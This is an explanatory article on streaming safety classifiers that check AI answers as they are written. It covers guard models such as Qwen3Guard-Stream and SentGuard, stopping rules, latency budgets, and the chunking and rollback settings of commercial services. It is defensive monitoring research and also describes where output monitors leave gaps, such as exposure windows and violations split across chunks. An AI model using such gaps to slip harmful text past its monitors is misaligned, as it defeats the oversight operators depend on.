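# Streaming and lightweight safety classifiers for AI systems that must respond in under a second

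## What is a streaming safety classifier, and why does delay matter?

A safety classifier is a program that reads a user's request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and judges whether it is harmful. Companies that run chatbots and voice assistants use classifiers alongside the language model that writes the answers (the generating model), because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Most classifiers in use read finished text. A streaming safety classifier judges an answer while the generating model is still writing it, so the product can cut the answer off partway. Chat products usually show words as the model produces them, and voice products speak them, so a verdict on the finished answer comes after the user has read or heard most of it.

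### How a model writes an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer typically has an attention block, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026, *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*). Qwen3-235B, one of the models the paper considers, has 94 such layers. A layer's output numbers are called its activations. They are the model's working representation of the text at that layer, and a safety classifier can read them instead of the words.

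The model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one pass, processing all the tokens in parallel. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so it needs its own pass through all the layers. The model caches intermediate results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but it must still generate the tokens in order.

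A classifier built on the same kind of network can read a finished answer in one parallel pass. Unless the classifier writes out its own reasoning before deciding, this usually takes a small fraction of the time the generating model took to write the answer. So when a product checks complete answers, most of the delay comes from waiting for the model to finish writing, and a faster classifier reduces the total delay only slightly.

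Engineers measure the speed of the two stages separately. Time to first token is the wait from sending a request to receiving the first token of the answer, and it can include queueing and network delays as well as the time spent reading the prompt. Time per output token is the average interval between tokens after that, so 10 milliseconds per token means 100 tokens a second for one user. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 99.2 for the 70-billion version. MLCommons (2026), which runs the MLPerf speed benchmarks, allows 15 milliseconds per token in the interactive test of one large open model and 80 in the less demanding server test. The examples below assume 20 milliseconds per token, which is an ordinary speed.

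### Scores, thresholds and errors

Developers traditionally train a safety classifier on many examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common, as OpenAI explains in introducing a newer kind of model that takes the policy as input. The classifier usually outputs a score. For example, OpenAI's moderation service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, together with a yes-or-no flag.

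A threshold turns the score into a decision. In a typical commercial filter, as *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes it, text goes through if its score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise the user gets nothing. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Whoever runs the product chooses the threshold, and two operators with the same classifier can reasonably choose differently.

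Counting the results takes four numbers. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71, which papers often print as 71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier that flagged all 1,000 answers would have an F1 of only 0.18, with perfect recall but 10% precision.

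Most papers report F1 first, but it depends on how much of the test set is harmful. If the same classifier checks 100,000 answers with the same 100 harmful ones among them, it still catches 80, but at a 5% false-positive rate it now also flags 4,995 harmless answers. Precision drops to 1.6% and F1 to 0.03, though the classifier has not changed. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in most products, so the false-positive rate is often more useful than F1 for deciding whether to deploy a classifier.

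The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. One of Kavumba and colleagues' test sets contains 813 unsafe answers and no safe ones, so every flag is correct. Their largest model's recall of 95.1% therefore gives an F1 of 97.5, and neither figure measures false alarms, which they test on a different set.

### Holding an answer back or letting it out

Kumar and colleagues count both added delay and wrongly blocked text as losses of usability. The loss from delay depends mostly on what the product does with the answer before the classifier's verdict arrives.

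A 300-token answer generated at 20 milliseconds per token takes 6 seconds to write. A full-response check classifies the answer once, after it is complete. The operator can hold the text back until the check is done, but the user then waits 6 seconds plus the time of the check, even though the first words were ready almost immediately. Or the operator can show the text as it is generated and check it at the end. If the harmful part begins at token 100, it appears after 2 seconds and stays on the screen for another 4. Kavumba and colleagues call this period the exposure window. The product can delete the text after the check, but the user may already have read or copied it.

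Holding answers back slows every user down, including the great majority whose answers are harmless, while exposure affects only users whose answers are harmful. This partly explains why the developers of a low-stakes chat product might accept exposure and those of a medical one might not.

Suppliers let developers choose whether to check output before showing it or while showing it. According to *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit, the default is to finish all checks before showing any output, which OpenAI recommends where compliance is critical. The faster setting sends text to the user immediately and runs the output checks in parallel, but OpenAI warns that violating content may briefly appear. Developers who request OpenAI's moderation scores with a streamed answer still get them only after the full output is available.

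Amazon's cloud service has a default mode in between, which holds back one or more chunks of the answer, scans them and then releases them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The alternative mode releases chunks immediately and blocks later ones if a scan finds a problem, but it cannot mask sensitive information. If the default mode held back 50 tokens at a time, the user in the example would wait about 1 second for the first words instead of 6, but the classifier would have to assess those tokens without the text that follows.

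A streaming classifier runs alongside the generating model and checks each prefix, the part of the answer produced so far. If a verdict takes less than 20 milliseconds, it is ready before the next token, and the product can stop the answer there. In the example, the generating model would stop at or shortly after token 100 instead of writing all 300. The user would see little of the harmful answer, and harmless answers would not be delayed. Such speeds are realistic. Kavumba and colleagues timed guard models, which are separate models that classify prompts or answers, and found that they needed between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

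But computing time is only part of a streaming classifier's delay. The classifier may also need more text before the harm is recognisable. At this speed, a classifier that decides in 5 milliseconds but needs 50 tokens of harmful text to classify it confidently lets a full second of that text through, and running the classifier on faster hardware would not change that.

### Prompts are complete, answers are not

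Many products use one guard model for both prompts and answers, although the two jobs differ. The classifier checks a prompt once, with the full text available, and if the product waits for the result, the check adds to the time to first token. An answer in progress has to be checked repeatedly, with only part of the text available each time.

Prompts are much easier to check than answers, but answers are checked too, partly because a prompt does not determine whether its answer will be harmful. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Of the 18,768 answers to harmful prompts, 6,091 were benign, about a third, while 160 answers to prompts that were not harmful were themselves harmful. These proportions are a poor guide to live traffic, because the researchers had an uncensored model write some of the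 answers to obtain more harmful ones. Still, a product meant to block only harmful answers would have wrongly blocked the 6,091 benign ones and allowed the 160 harmful ones if it had judged only the prompts.

Classifiers trained on whole texts have trouble judging fragments. OpenAI warns developers in *Streaming API responses* that partial completions may be more difficult to evaluate. According to Li and colleagues, a classifier trained on complete answers judges better as it sees more of the answer, so it tends to stop harmful output late when a product runs it on unfinished answers.

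### Why conversation leaves so little time

Troch and colleagues consider a few hundred extra milliseconds acceptable in written chat. An MLPerf test for interactive chat with a 70-billion-parameter model is stricter. It requires the first token within 450 milliseconds in 99% of cases, on the ground that users expect a near-instant reply.

Speech allows less delay, because people are used to very short gaps between turns. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, give a typical pause between speakers of around 200 milliseconds. A ten-language comparison, summarised in the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, found a mean of 208 milliseconds after yes-or-no questions, with averages from about 7 milliseconds for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. People need more than 600 milliseconds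 to produce an utterance, so Levinson and Torreira infer that listeners predict the end of a turn and prepare their reply while the other person is still talking.

A voice assistant that waits for the user to finish has no such head start. It must detect that the user has stopped, transcribe the speech, get the first words from the language model and turn them into sound. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe agents that speak with patients by phone and must complete all these steps in under about a second. Detecting the end of speech and transcribing it take 150 to 300 milliseconds, and speech synthesis takes another 100 to 200. That leaves a few hundred milliseconds for the language model and any safety check that has to finish before the first word. Their model takes about 400 milliseconds to produce its first token,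 so little time remains for a safety check.

These are design targets, and the human gap describes conversation between people, which is not quite the same as the delay they will tolerate from a machine. Working systems often miss both. *Voice-Light* (2026) reports a median wait of 758 milliseconds for the first audio in a small trial with one operator and 36 spoken replies. The research system that Chen, Chen and colleagues deployed in *TASTE2* (2026) took 2.7 seconds on average. A safety check that adds another half-second is even harder to justify in a product that is already that slow.

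### Four ways of being fast

Developers have four main ways to make a check fit into the time available. They can score prefixes of the answer, so that a verdict is ready before the answer is complete. They can use a smaller guard model, which needs less computation per verdict. If they have access to the generating model's internals, they can reuse its computation by attaching a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. They can also use less computation on easy cases. OpenAI, for example, uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content that its slower safety model should assess.

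Developers often combine these, but only scoring prefixes removes the 6-second wait in the example above. A tiny guard model that reads only complete answers still can't classify one until the sixth second, however fast it runs.

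## How does a classifier check an answer while it is still being written?

The simplest way to check an unfinished answer is to treat it as a finished one. For example, after every 32 tokens, the product can send the user's prompt and everything written so far to an ordinary guard model, until the answer ends or the guard model flags it. This works with any guard model and needs no new training. Li and colleagues name two open-source toolkits, LLM Guard and Guardrails, that check unfinished answers with classifiers built for complete ones.

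A guard model that checks the whole answer so far every 32 tokens reads the same text many times. A 320-token answer needs ten checks, covering 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 320 tokens, so the guard model reads 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1,760 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the answer. With n evenly spaced checks, the multiple is (n + 1) / 2, so it grows as the answer gets longer. A 3,200-token answer needs 100 checks, and the guard model reads 161,600 tokens, or 50.5 times the length. These totals leave out the user's prompt and the guard model's instructions, which it also rereads at every check.

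Each check can still be quick because a guard model processes all the text it is given in parallel. Repeating the checks mostly uses more computing power, but it adds delay when many conversations share the same hardware and their checks have to queue.

Caching removes most of the repetition. A guard model that reads strictly from left to right can store its intermediate results, as the generating model does, because later text cannot change the results for earlier text. Each check then processes only the 32 new tokens, for a total of about 320 tokens over the whole 320-token answer. This doesn't work for classifiers that read in both directions, such as ModernBERT, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, because every new token changes the results for all the old ones.

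Caching also helps less when a guard model writes its verdict as text. Qwen3Guard-Gen, one of two kinds of guard model presented in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), replies in three short lines giving the safety level, the type of harm and whether the answer was a refusal. Some of its instructions come after the conversation, so even with caching it has to reread them at every check, and it also has to write a new reply each time.

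### Reading each token once

The streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, is a Qwen3 language model with extra classification layers on top, and it comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It classifies text and does not write a reply. An ordinary language model chooses the next token using the activations of its final layer, known as the last hidden state. The hidden state at a given token draws on all the text up to that point, so a classifier can also use it to judge that text.

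Qwen3Guard-Stream has two classification heads, which are small sets of trained weights that take the last hidden state as input. One classifies the user's prompt and the other classifies the answer, using the same structure. Each head first multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of weights and rescales the result, giving x = LayerNorm(W<sub>pre</sub> h). It then computes two sets of probabilities, softmax(W<sub>risk</sub> x) for how severe the harm is and softmax(W<sub>cat</sub> x) for what type of harm it is. Softmax converts a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The types of harm include violence, self-harm and personal information. Prompts have one more type than answers, for attempts to override the generating model's instructions.

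In a conversation, the steps are as follows:

1. The product sends the user's prompt to the generating model and the guard model at the same time.
2. The guard model reads the whole prompt, and the prompt head gives a verdict at its last token. The product can end the conversation there.
3. Otherwise the generating model starts its answer, and the product forwards each new token to the guard model.
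4. The guard model processes that one token, using its stored results for everything before it, and the answer head gives a verdict on the prefix.

Each token therefore goes through the guard model once. To measure the saving, Zhao and colleagues resubmitted growing answers to Qwen3Guard-Gen every 32 tokens, as in the naive method, and compared its running time with that of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Qwen3Guard-Stream's time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while Qwen3Guard-Gen's grew much faster. The gap would probably have been smaller if they had compared Qwen3Guard-Stream with a guard model that used caching.

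Even when it reads each token only once, an 8-billion-parameter guard model does roughly as much work per token as a generating model of the same size, so running the two side by side about doubles the computation. Developers can cut some of the overhead by sending tokens in small groups. In its example code for a fast serving engine, Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models, sends the guard model 8 tokens at a time. The model still returns a verdict for each token, but all eight arrive after the eighth token, so at 20 milliseconds per token the verdict on the first token is up to 140 milliseconds late.

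The answer head rates the severity of text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Text is controversial if its harm depends on context, or if different products would reasonably treat it differently. The operator chooses between a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. A children's product and a tool for crime novelists could therefore run the same model in different modes, without either operator tuning a numerical threshold.

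A developer can forward tokens directly from the generating model to the guard model only if both use the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one an identifying number. A model can't interpret numbers from a tokenizer it wasn't trained with. Qwen therefore recommends the streaming guard for generating models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. With any other model, the developer has to turn the output back into text and tokenize it again. While the answer is still being written, the text so far may end partway through what Qwen3 would treat as a single token. The developer can wait for a few more characters, which adds a little delay, or pass on a fragment that would rarely have appeared in the guard model's training data.

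### From many verdicts to one decision

A classifier that gives a verdict at every token has hundreds of chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake, while a check of the full response has only one. Suppose the classifier gives 300 verdicts on a harmless answer, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. If a single unsafe verdict is enough to stop the answer, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 26%.

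Raising the threshold for each verdict helps, but developers also change how many unsafe verdicts it takes to stop an answer. Li and colleagues do this in their Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), a classifier that scores how much each new token contributes to the answer's harmfulness. A token counts as harmful if its score reaches a threshold, and the product stops the answer after k harmful tokens, a method they call delay-k detection. The harmful tokens don't have to be adjacent, so with k = 2, one harmful token in the first sentence and another in the fifth would be enough.

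Qwen3Guard-Stream uses debouncing, an electronics term for ignoring a switch's brief flickers. Zhao and colleagues flag an answer at a token only if that token and the one before it both get an unsafe or controversial verdict. Under the same assumptions as before, an answer has 299 pairs of neighbouring verdicts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of both being wrong, so about 0.03% of harmless answers would trigger a false alarm.

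The rules differ more on long answers:

| Rule for stopping | False alarms, 300 verdicts | False alarms, 3,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe verdict | 26% | 95% |
| Four in total (delay-k, k = 4) | 0.03% | 35% |
| Two in a row (debouncing) | 0.03% | 0.3% |

A running total never goes down, so occasional errors alone will eventually bring a long enough answer to any fixed k. Debouncing discards an isolated error as soon as the next verdict is safe. An operator using delay-k on long answers could avoid the problem by counting harmful tokens only among the last 100 or so.

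Real classifiers gain much less from either rule, because their errors are not independent. The verdicts at tokens 150 and 151 come from the same model processing almost the same text. If it mistakes a harmless explanation of how locks work for advice to burglars at token 150, it will probably do so again at token 151. Suppose the overall error rate stays at 0.1%, but a wrong verdict has a 50% chance of repeating at the next token. About 14% of harmless 300-token answers would contain at least one wrong verdict, and about 7% would contain two in a row. Debouncing would therefore halve the false alarms, instead of cutting them almost a thousandfold as it would if errors were independent.

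Li and colleagues found that raising k on real text increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. They chose k = 4 for all three sizes of SCM because it gave the best balance on their validation data. They also tested four classifiers that had been trained on complete answers, running them on every prefix. The best setting was k = 10, the highest value they tried, for three of these classifiers and k = 5 for the other. These classifiers evidently gave so many false verdicts on fragments that they needed a higher k, which is one reason to train a classifier on prefixes.

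Waiting for more verdicts also lets more harmful text through. With a verdict at every token, debouncing delays the stop by one token, or 20 milliseconds in the running example. Delay-k with k = 4 delays it by at least three tokens. The delay is often longer because SCM was trained to label only nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful, and these have words labeled harmless between them. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's products, where a missed harm is worse than a false alarm, and a larger k for customer service.

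The stopping rule isn't part of the model, so two products can use the same classifier and behave differently. Mozilla.ai's software for running guard models includes a wrapper for *Qwen3Guard-Stream* that takes the worst severity of any token, without requiring a second flagged token to confirm it, so one wrongly flagged token is enough to fail an answer. The wrapper should therefore produce more false alarms than Zhao and colleagues found with their two-in-a-row rule.

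### How often to check

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give a general way to describe when a classifier runs. If an answer y has T tokens, a checking schedule is a list of positions

Γ(y) = (γ<sub>1</sub>, γ<sub>2</sub>, …, γ<sub>K</sub>), with 1 ≤ γ<sub>1</sub> < … < γ<sub>K</sub> ≤ T.

A schedule lists the token positions at which the classifier runs. At each one, the classifier reads the prompt and the answer up to that point, and flags the answer if the probability of harm reaches a threshold. For an answer of T tokens, checking every token is the schedule (1, 2, …, T), and checking only the full response is the schedule (T). The rule for when to run a check can use only the text so far. It can't place a check 20 tokens before the end, for example, because the answer's final length isn't yet known.

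Between these extremes, a product can check every p tokens, or at the end of every sentence. It can also cut the answer into chunks and check each one with only a little of the text before it. The table compares these options for a 320-token answer at 20 milliseconds per token, assuming sentences of 10 tokens. The last column gives the longest possible wait from the unsafe boundary (the first point at which the text so far is harmful) to the next check.

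| Schedule | Checks | Tokens read without caching | Longest wait for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 320 | 51,360 | none |
| Every 8 tokens | 40 | 6,560 | 0.14 s |
| Every 10-token sentence | 32 | 5,280 | 0.18 s |
| Every 32 tokens | 10 | 1,760 | 0.62 s |
| 200-token chunks, 50-token overlap | 2 | 370 | 3.98 s |
| Complete answer | 1 | 320 | 6.38 s |

If a classifier needs 30 tokens of harmful text to recognise the harm, checking every token instead of every 8 detects it at most 7 tokens sooner, after 30 tokens rather than 37. Checking less often also gives fewer chances for a false alarm, but if errors are correlated between checks, false alarms fall by less than the drop in the number of checks suggests.

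Yu and colleagues favour checking whole sentences because a prefix that stops mid-sentence can be ambiguous. "The easiest way to kill a" could end in "background process" or in something harmful, and a classifier that has to give a verdict before the sentence ends lacks the words that would settle which is meant. This is a good reason not to act on a single mid-sentence verdict, but a weaker reason not to check every token, since a product can run Qwen3Guard-Stream at every token and act on its verdicts only at punctuation marks.

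Their sentences are also short, averaging about 10 tokens, so many are only clauses. The program that splits the text breaks it at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, in both English and Chinese. It doesn't treat abbreviations, decimal numbers, web addresses or computer code differently, so it would split "3.5" in two. A long passage without any of these marks would go unchecked until the next one, so a product that relied on sentences would also need a maximum length.

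### Holding back one sentence

Checking at sentence boundaries lets a product hide most of the checking time from the user. In Yu and colleagues' design, a buffer collects tokens until a sentence is complete. SentGuard, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, then checks the answer so far while the generating model writes the next sentence into the buffer. The user sees only sentences that have passed the check.

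SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check on average. It writes its verdict as text, but puts the word "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" first and the supporting details afterwards, so the product can act on the verdict before the rest is ready. With 10-token sentences at 20 milliseconds per token, an answer whose third sentence is harmful would go like this:

| Time | Generating model | SentGuard | User's screen |
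|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 ms | Writes sentence 1 | Waits | Empty |
| 200–400 ms | Writes sentence 2 | Passes sentence 1 at 236 ms | Shows sentence 1 from 236 ms |
| 400–600 ms | Writes sentence 3 | Passes sentences 1–2 at 436 ms | Shows sentence 2 from 436 ms |
| 600–636 ms | Starts sentence 4 | Flags sentences 1–3 at 636 ms | Still shows sentences 1–2 |

The product discards the third sentence before the user sees it, along with about two tokens of the fourth. This works only if SentGuard recognises the harm by the end of the sentence in which it begins. If it needs one more sentence, the user will already have read the harmful one.

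For a harmless answer, the cost depends on whether the check takes longer than writing the next sentence. Let N be the number of tokens, M the number of sentences, v the writing speed in tokens per second and D the time per check. Yu and colleagues estimate the total time as

N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − N/(Mv)).

N/v is the time the generating model needs to write the answer. Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing an average sentence, and it is zero if the check finishes first. The final D is for the last sentence, whose check has no further writing to overlap with.

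The average answer in Yu and colleagues' paper has 160 tokens in 16 sentences. At 20 milliseconds per token, it takes 3.2 seconds to write. Each check takes 36 milliseconds and runs while the generating model spends 200 milliseconds writing the next sentence, so checking delays the finished answer by only 36 milliseconds. If the model waited for every verdict before continuing, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues found the same 36-millisecond delay at every speed they tried from 20 to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, a check took longer than writing the average sentence, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

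These figures come from a simulation that replays answers with an average sentence length and an average checking time. In practice, there would be some pauses, because some sentences are only two or three tokens long and some checks take longer when the hardware is busy. The figures also measure only when the answer finishes. In the example above, the first words reach the screen after 236 milliseconds instead of 20, because the first sentence must be completed and checked before the user sees it. That delay is acceptable in written chat, but it would use much of the few hundred milliseconds available in a voice product.

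Stopping a harmful answer early also saves computation, because the generating model doesn't have to finish it. Across five test sets, SentGuard's average savings ranged from 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer. In products with few harmful requests, these savings probably won't offset the computation the checks use.

### Chunks in commercial services

Commercial filters tend to check larger pieces of text. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit splits the answer into chunks of 200 tokens by default, according to its *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. In total, the classifier processes at most 1.25 times the length of the answer, and the developer can use any guard model without worrying about caching.

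The classifier saves work by leaving out the earlier text. By the fifth chunk, it no longer has the beginning of the answer, so it may miss an instruction that is harmful only given the first paragraph. NVIDIA's developer guide, *Stream Smarter and Safer*, recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. It warns that using 128-token chunks reduces the delay but can cause the classifier to miss violations that span chunks.

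NVIDIA lets developers release text before or after checking it, and the default is to release it first. If the text then fails the check, the service sends an error message and ends the stream, but the user already has the text. At 20 milliseconds per token, a harmful passage at the start of a 200-token chunk could be on the screen for 4 seconds before the check begins. If the developer holds text back instead, the user waits 4 seconds for the first words. NVIDIA's sample settings for low delay use chunks of 50 tokens with an overlap of 20, which cuts that wait to 1 second, while those for maximum safety hold back 300 tokens at a time.

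It is unclear how much time releasing text first saves. The developer guide describes tokens going to the user as the generating model writes them, but the flow diagram in the configuration documentation shows the buffer filling to the full chunk size before any text goes out. If the diagram is accurate, the user still waits for 200 tokens, and the setting saves only the time the check takes. A developer who needs the first words to appear quickly should measure the delay before relying on this setting.

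By default, Microsoft's Azure service fills a buffer with text, checks it and then releases the contents together, so the answer appears in blocks instead of word by word, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, describes answers from Azure arriving slowly and "in big chunks". It lists a fix suggested by users, which is to switch on Azure's asynchronous filter.

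The asynchronous filter releases every token immediately and runs the checks in the background. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At roughly four characters per token in English, this is about 250 tokens, or 5 seconds of writing in the running example. The service also regularly reports how many characters it has checked and which part of the text each verdict covers, so an application can remove the right passage from the screen. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the verdict that stops the answer covers characters 65 to 1,056, a large part of a song.

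Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for applications that cannot remove text after showing it. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal tools and writing assistants. With the asynchronous filter, text flagged only after release might not qualify for Microsoft's promise to protect customers against copyright claims. In both modes, customers pay for the tokens the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

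AWS describes its default mode, which also holds text back, as the more accurate one. Holding text back prevents the user from receiving any chunk the classifier has flagged, but it doesn't improve the classifier's judgment of a given chunk.

None of these defaults suits a product that has to respond in under a second and must not show harmful text. Large chunks make sense when each check is a separate request to a general-purpose guard model, since fewer requests cost less and each one has more context. A streaming classifier that reads each token once can check much more often while reading about the same amount of text, so the product needs to hold back only a few tokens.

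### Going back instead of stopping

Instead of ending the conversation when a classifier flags an answer, the product can replace the rest of the answer with a refusal, hand the request to another model, or delete the harmful part and have the generating model try again. Zhao and colleagues tested the last option with an existing framework, CARE. In CARE, the product holds the newest tokens in a buffer. If the classifier flags them, the product rolls the answer back to before the harmful part, prompts the generating model to reflect on the problem, and has it continue from there.

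The experiment used a buffer of 40 tokens and allowed up to five retries. Qwen3-4B generated the answers in two modes, either directly or after writing out its reasoning, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream checked the output. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that includes many attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Two other models judged the results so that the evaluation did not depend on Qwen3Guard's own judgments.

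| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, direct mode (judge: Qwen3-235B) | 47.5% | 85.7% |
| Safe answers, direct mode (judge: WildGuard) | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| Safe answers, reasoning mode (judge: Qwen3-235B) | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| Safe answers, reasoning mode (judge: WildGuard) | 59.0% | 88.9% |
| Average extra wait, direct mode | – | 70.1 tokens |
| Average extra wait, reasoning mode | – | 101.0 tokens |

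Both judges' ratings showed a large improvement but differed on how much harm remained. In reasoning mode, one judge rated 28% of answers unsafe after CARE, and the other rated 11% unsafe. The improvement was smaller in that mode, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm is harder to locate in informal reasoning text.

The extra wait is the average number of tokens that rollbacks add to the user's wait. At 20 milliseconds per token, it comes to 1.4 seconds in direct mode and 2 seconds in reasoning mode. Holding back 40 tokens delays the first words by another 0.8 seconds for every user. The average wait from rollbacks should be much shorter in ordinary use, because about 90% of the test prompts were harmful and harmless answers are rolled back only after a false alarm. But a user whose answer is rolled back may wait considerably longer than the average, especially if the first rewrite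 also fails.

The buffer also limits rollback, which can remove only text that the user has not yet seen. If the guard model takes 60 tokens to recognise a harmful passage, the first 20 or so will already be on the screen. A longer buffer would hold those tokens back, but every user would wait longer for the response to start.

Answer quality also improved, from 50.0 to 66.4 in direct mode and from 58.1 to 67.8 in reasoning mode. This suggests that the rewritten answers were not just refusals. However, Qwen3-235B scored both quality and safety, and it may have scored answers higher on quality partly because they were safer.

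Zhao and colleagues also tried retraining the generating model, using Qwen3Guard-Gen's verdicts as part of the reward. On the same prompts and with the same Qwen3-235B judge, the retrained model gave safe answers 86.5% of the time in direct mode and 83.4% in reasoning mode. It did about as well as CARE in direct mode and clearly better in reasoning mode, without a buffer or rollbacks. Retraining may therefore help more than adding rollback, but developers who use somebody else's model may not be able to retrain it.

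## How is a classifier trained to judge an unfinished answer?

A streaming classifier judges partial answers, but most safety datasets have only one label for each complete answer. Annotators often disagree about the exact token at which an answer turns harmful, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, so having people mark that token doesn't solve the problem. For their test set, the researchers asked people to mark only the first harmful sentence, and they still had to discard answers on which the annotators disagreed.

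A developer could train a classifier on complete answers and run it on prefixes despite the mismatch. Li and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance by running their four classifiers trained on complete answers on finished answers and on every prefix. F1 in this table is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Base model | F1, complete answers | F1, every prefix | False positives, complete answers | False positives, every prefix |
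|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

On prefixes, all four still caught more than 90% of the harmful answers, but the largest also stopped over a third of the harmless ones. Judging an answer at every token creates more chances for a false alarm, but that explains only part of the increase. SCM, which Li and colleagues trained to judge prefixes, also judges the answer at every token, and its three versions stopped only 2% to 4% of harmless answers. A classifier trained only on complete answers has had no chance to learn that a paragraph on how a poison works may be the start of a safety leaflet.

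Prefixes therefore need labels of their own, and developers disagree about what those labels should be.

### Copying the final label to every prefix

The option that takes the least work is to give every prefix the label of the complete answer. Anthropic did this for the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which are meant to stop people from extracting weapons instructions from its models. The classifier that checks answers gives a score at every token, and the product stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold, so Li and colleagues are mistaken to group these classifiers with systems that need complete outputs.

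This classifier is a language model with a small added output that converts its activations at token t into p<sub>t</sub>, the probability that the full answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), training minimises

λ · L<sub>NTP</sub> + Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> L<sub>BCE</sub>(y, p<sub>t</sub>).

L<sub>BCE</sub>, the binary cross-entropy, is −log p<sub>t</sub> for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p<sub>t</sub>) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability. L<sub>NTP</sub>, the usual next-token prediction loss, is weighted by λ and keeps the model close to ordinary language modelling while it learns to classify.

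Copying an answer's final label to each of its tokens marks words such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful answer, as Kavumba and colleagues object. But the classifier trains on many answers that begin the same way, so its score for an opening word reflects how often those answers are harmful. Suppose 1,000 training answers begin with "The" and 300 of them are harmful. The score that minimises the total loss at that token is 0.3, the harmful share, so a product with a threshold of 0.5 would let the answer continue. The method works poorly when the training data is small or unbalanced. If 700 of the 1,000 answers were harmful, the best score for "The" would be 0.7, even though hardly any answers in ordinary use are harmful.

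Because stopping an answer is irreversible, Sharma and colleagues also let p<sub>t</sub> be either the score at token t or the highest score so far. In a harmless 300-token answer, a single spike to 0.7 at token 50 adds −log 0.3, or about 1.2, to the loss once if p<sub>t</sub> is the score at token t. If p<sub>t</sub> is the highest score so far, the spike adds that amount again at each of the roughly 250 tokens that follow. Training on the highest score therefore makes the classifier learn to avoid isolated spikes, whereas debouncing only filters them out afterwards.

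The highest-score version performed better, but it can make training unstable because at each position only the top-scoring token receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with separate scores and shifted gradually to the highest score over the first three-quarters of training.

This first output classifier read the answer without the prompt, so it could miss an answer that is harmful only in the context of that prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes its successor, which reads the answer together with the conversation.

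### Marking the harmful words

Li and colleagues labelled individual words instead. They collected about 44,000 answers from an existing dataset and an uncensored model, and labelled the model's answers by a majority vote of three moderation tools. A language model then split each answer into sentences and labelled every sentence. They kept only the answers whose sentence labels agreed with the overall label, which left 29,000 in their dataset, FineHarm. In each harmful sentence, a program that identifies parts of speech labelled nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful, and words such as "the" and "of" as harmless.

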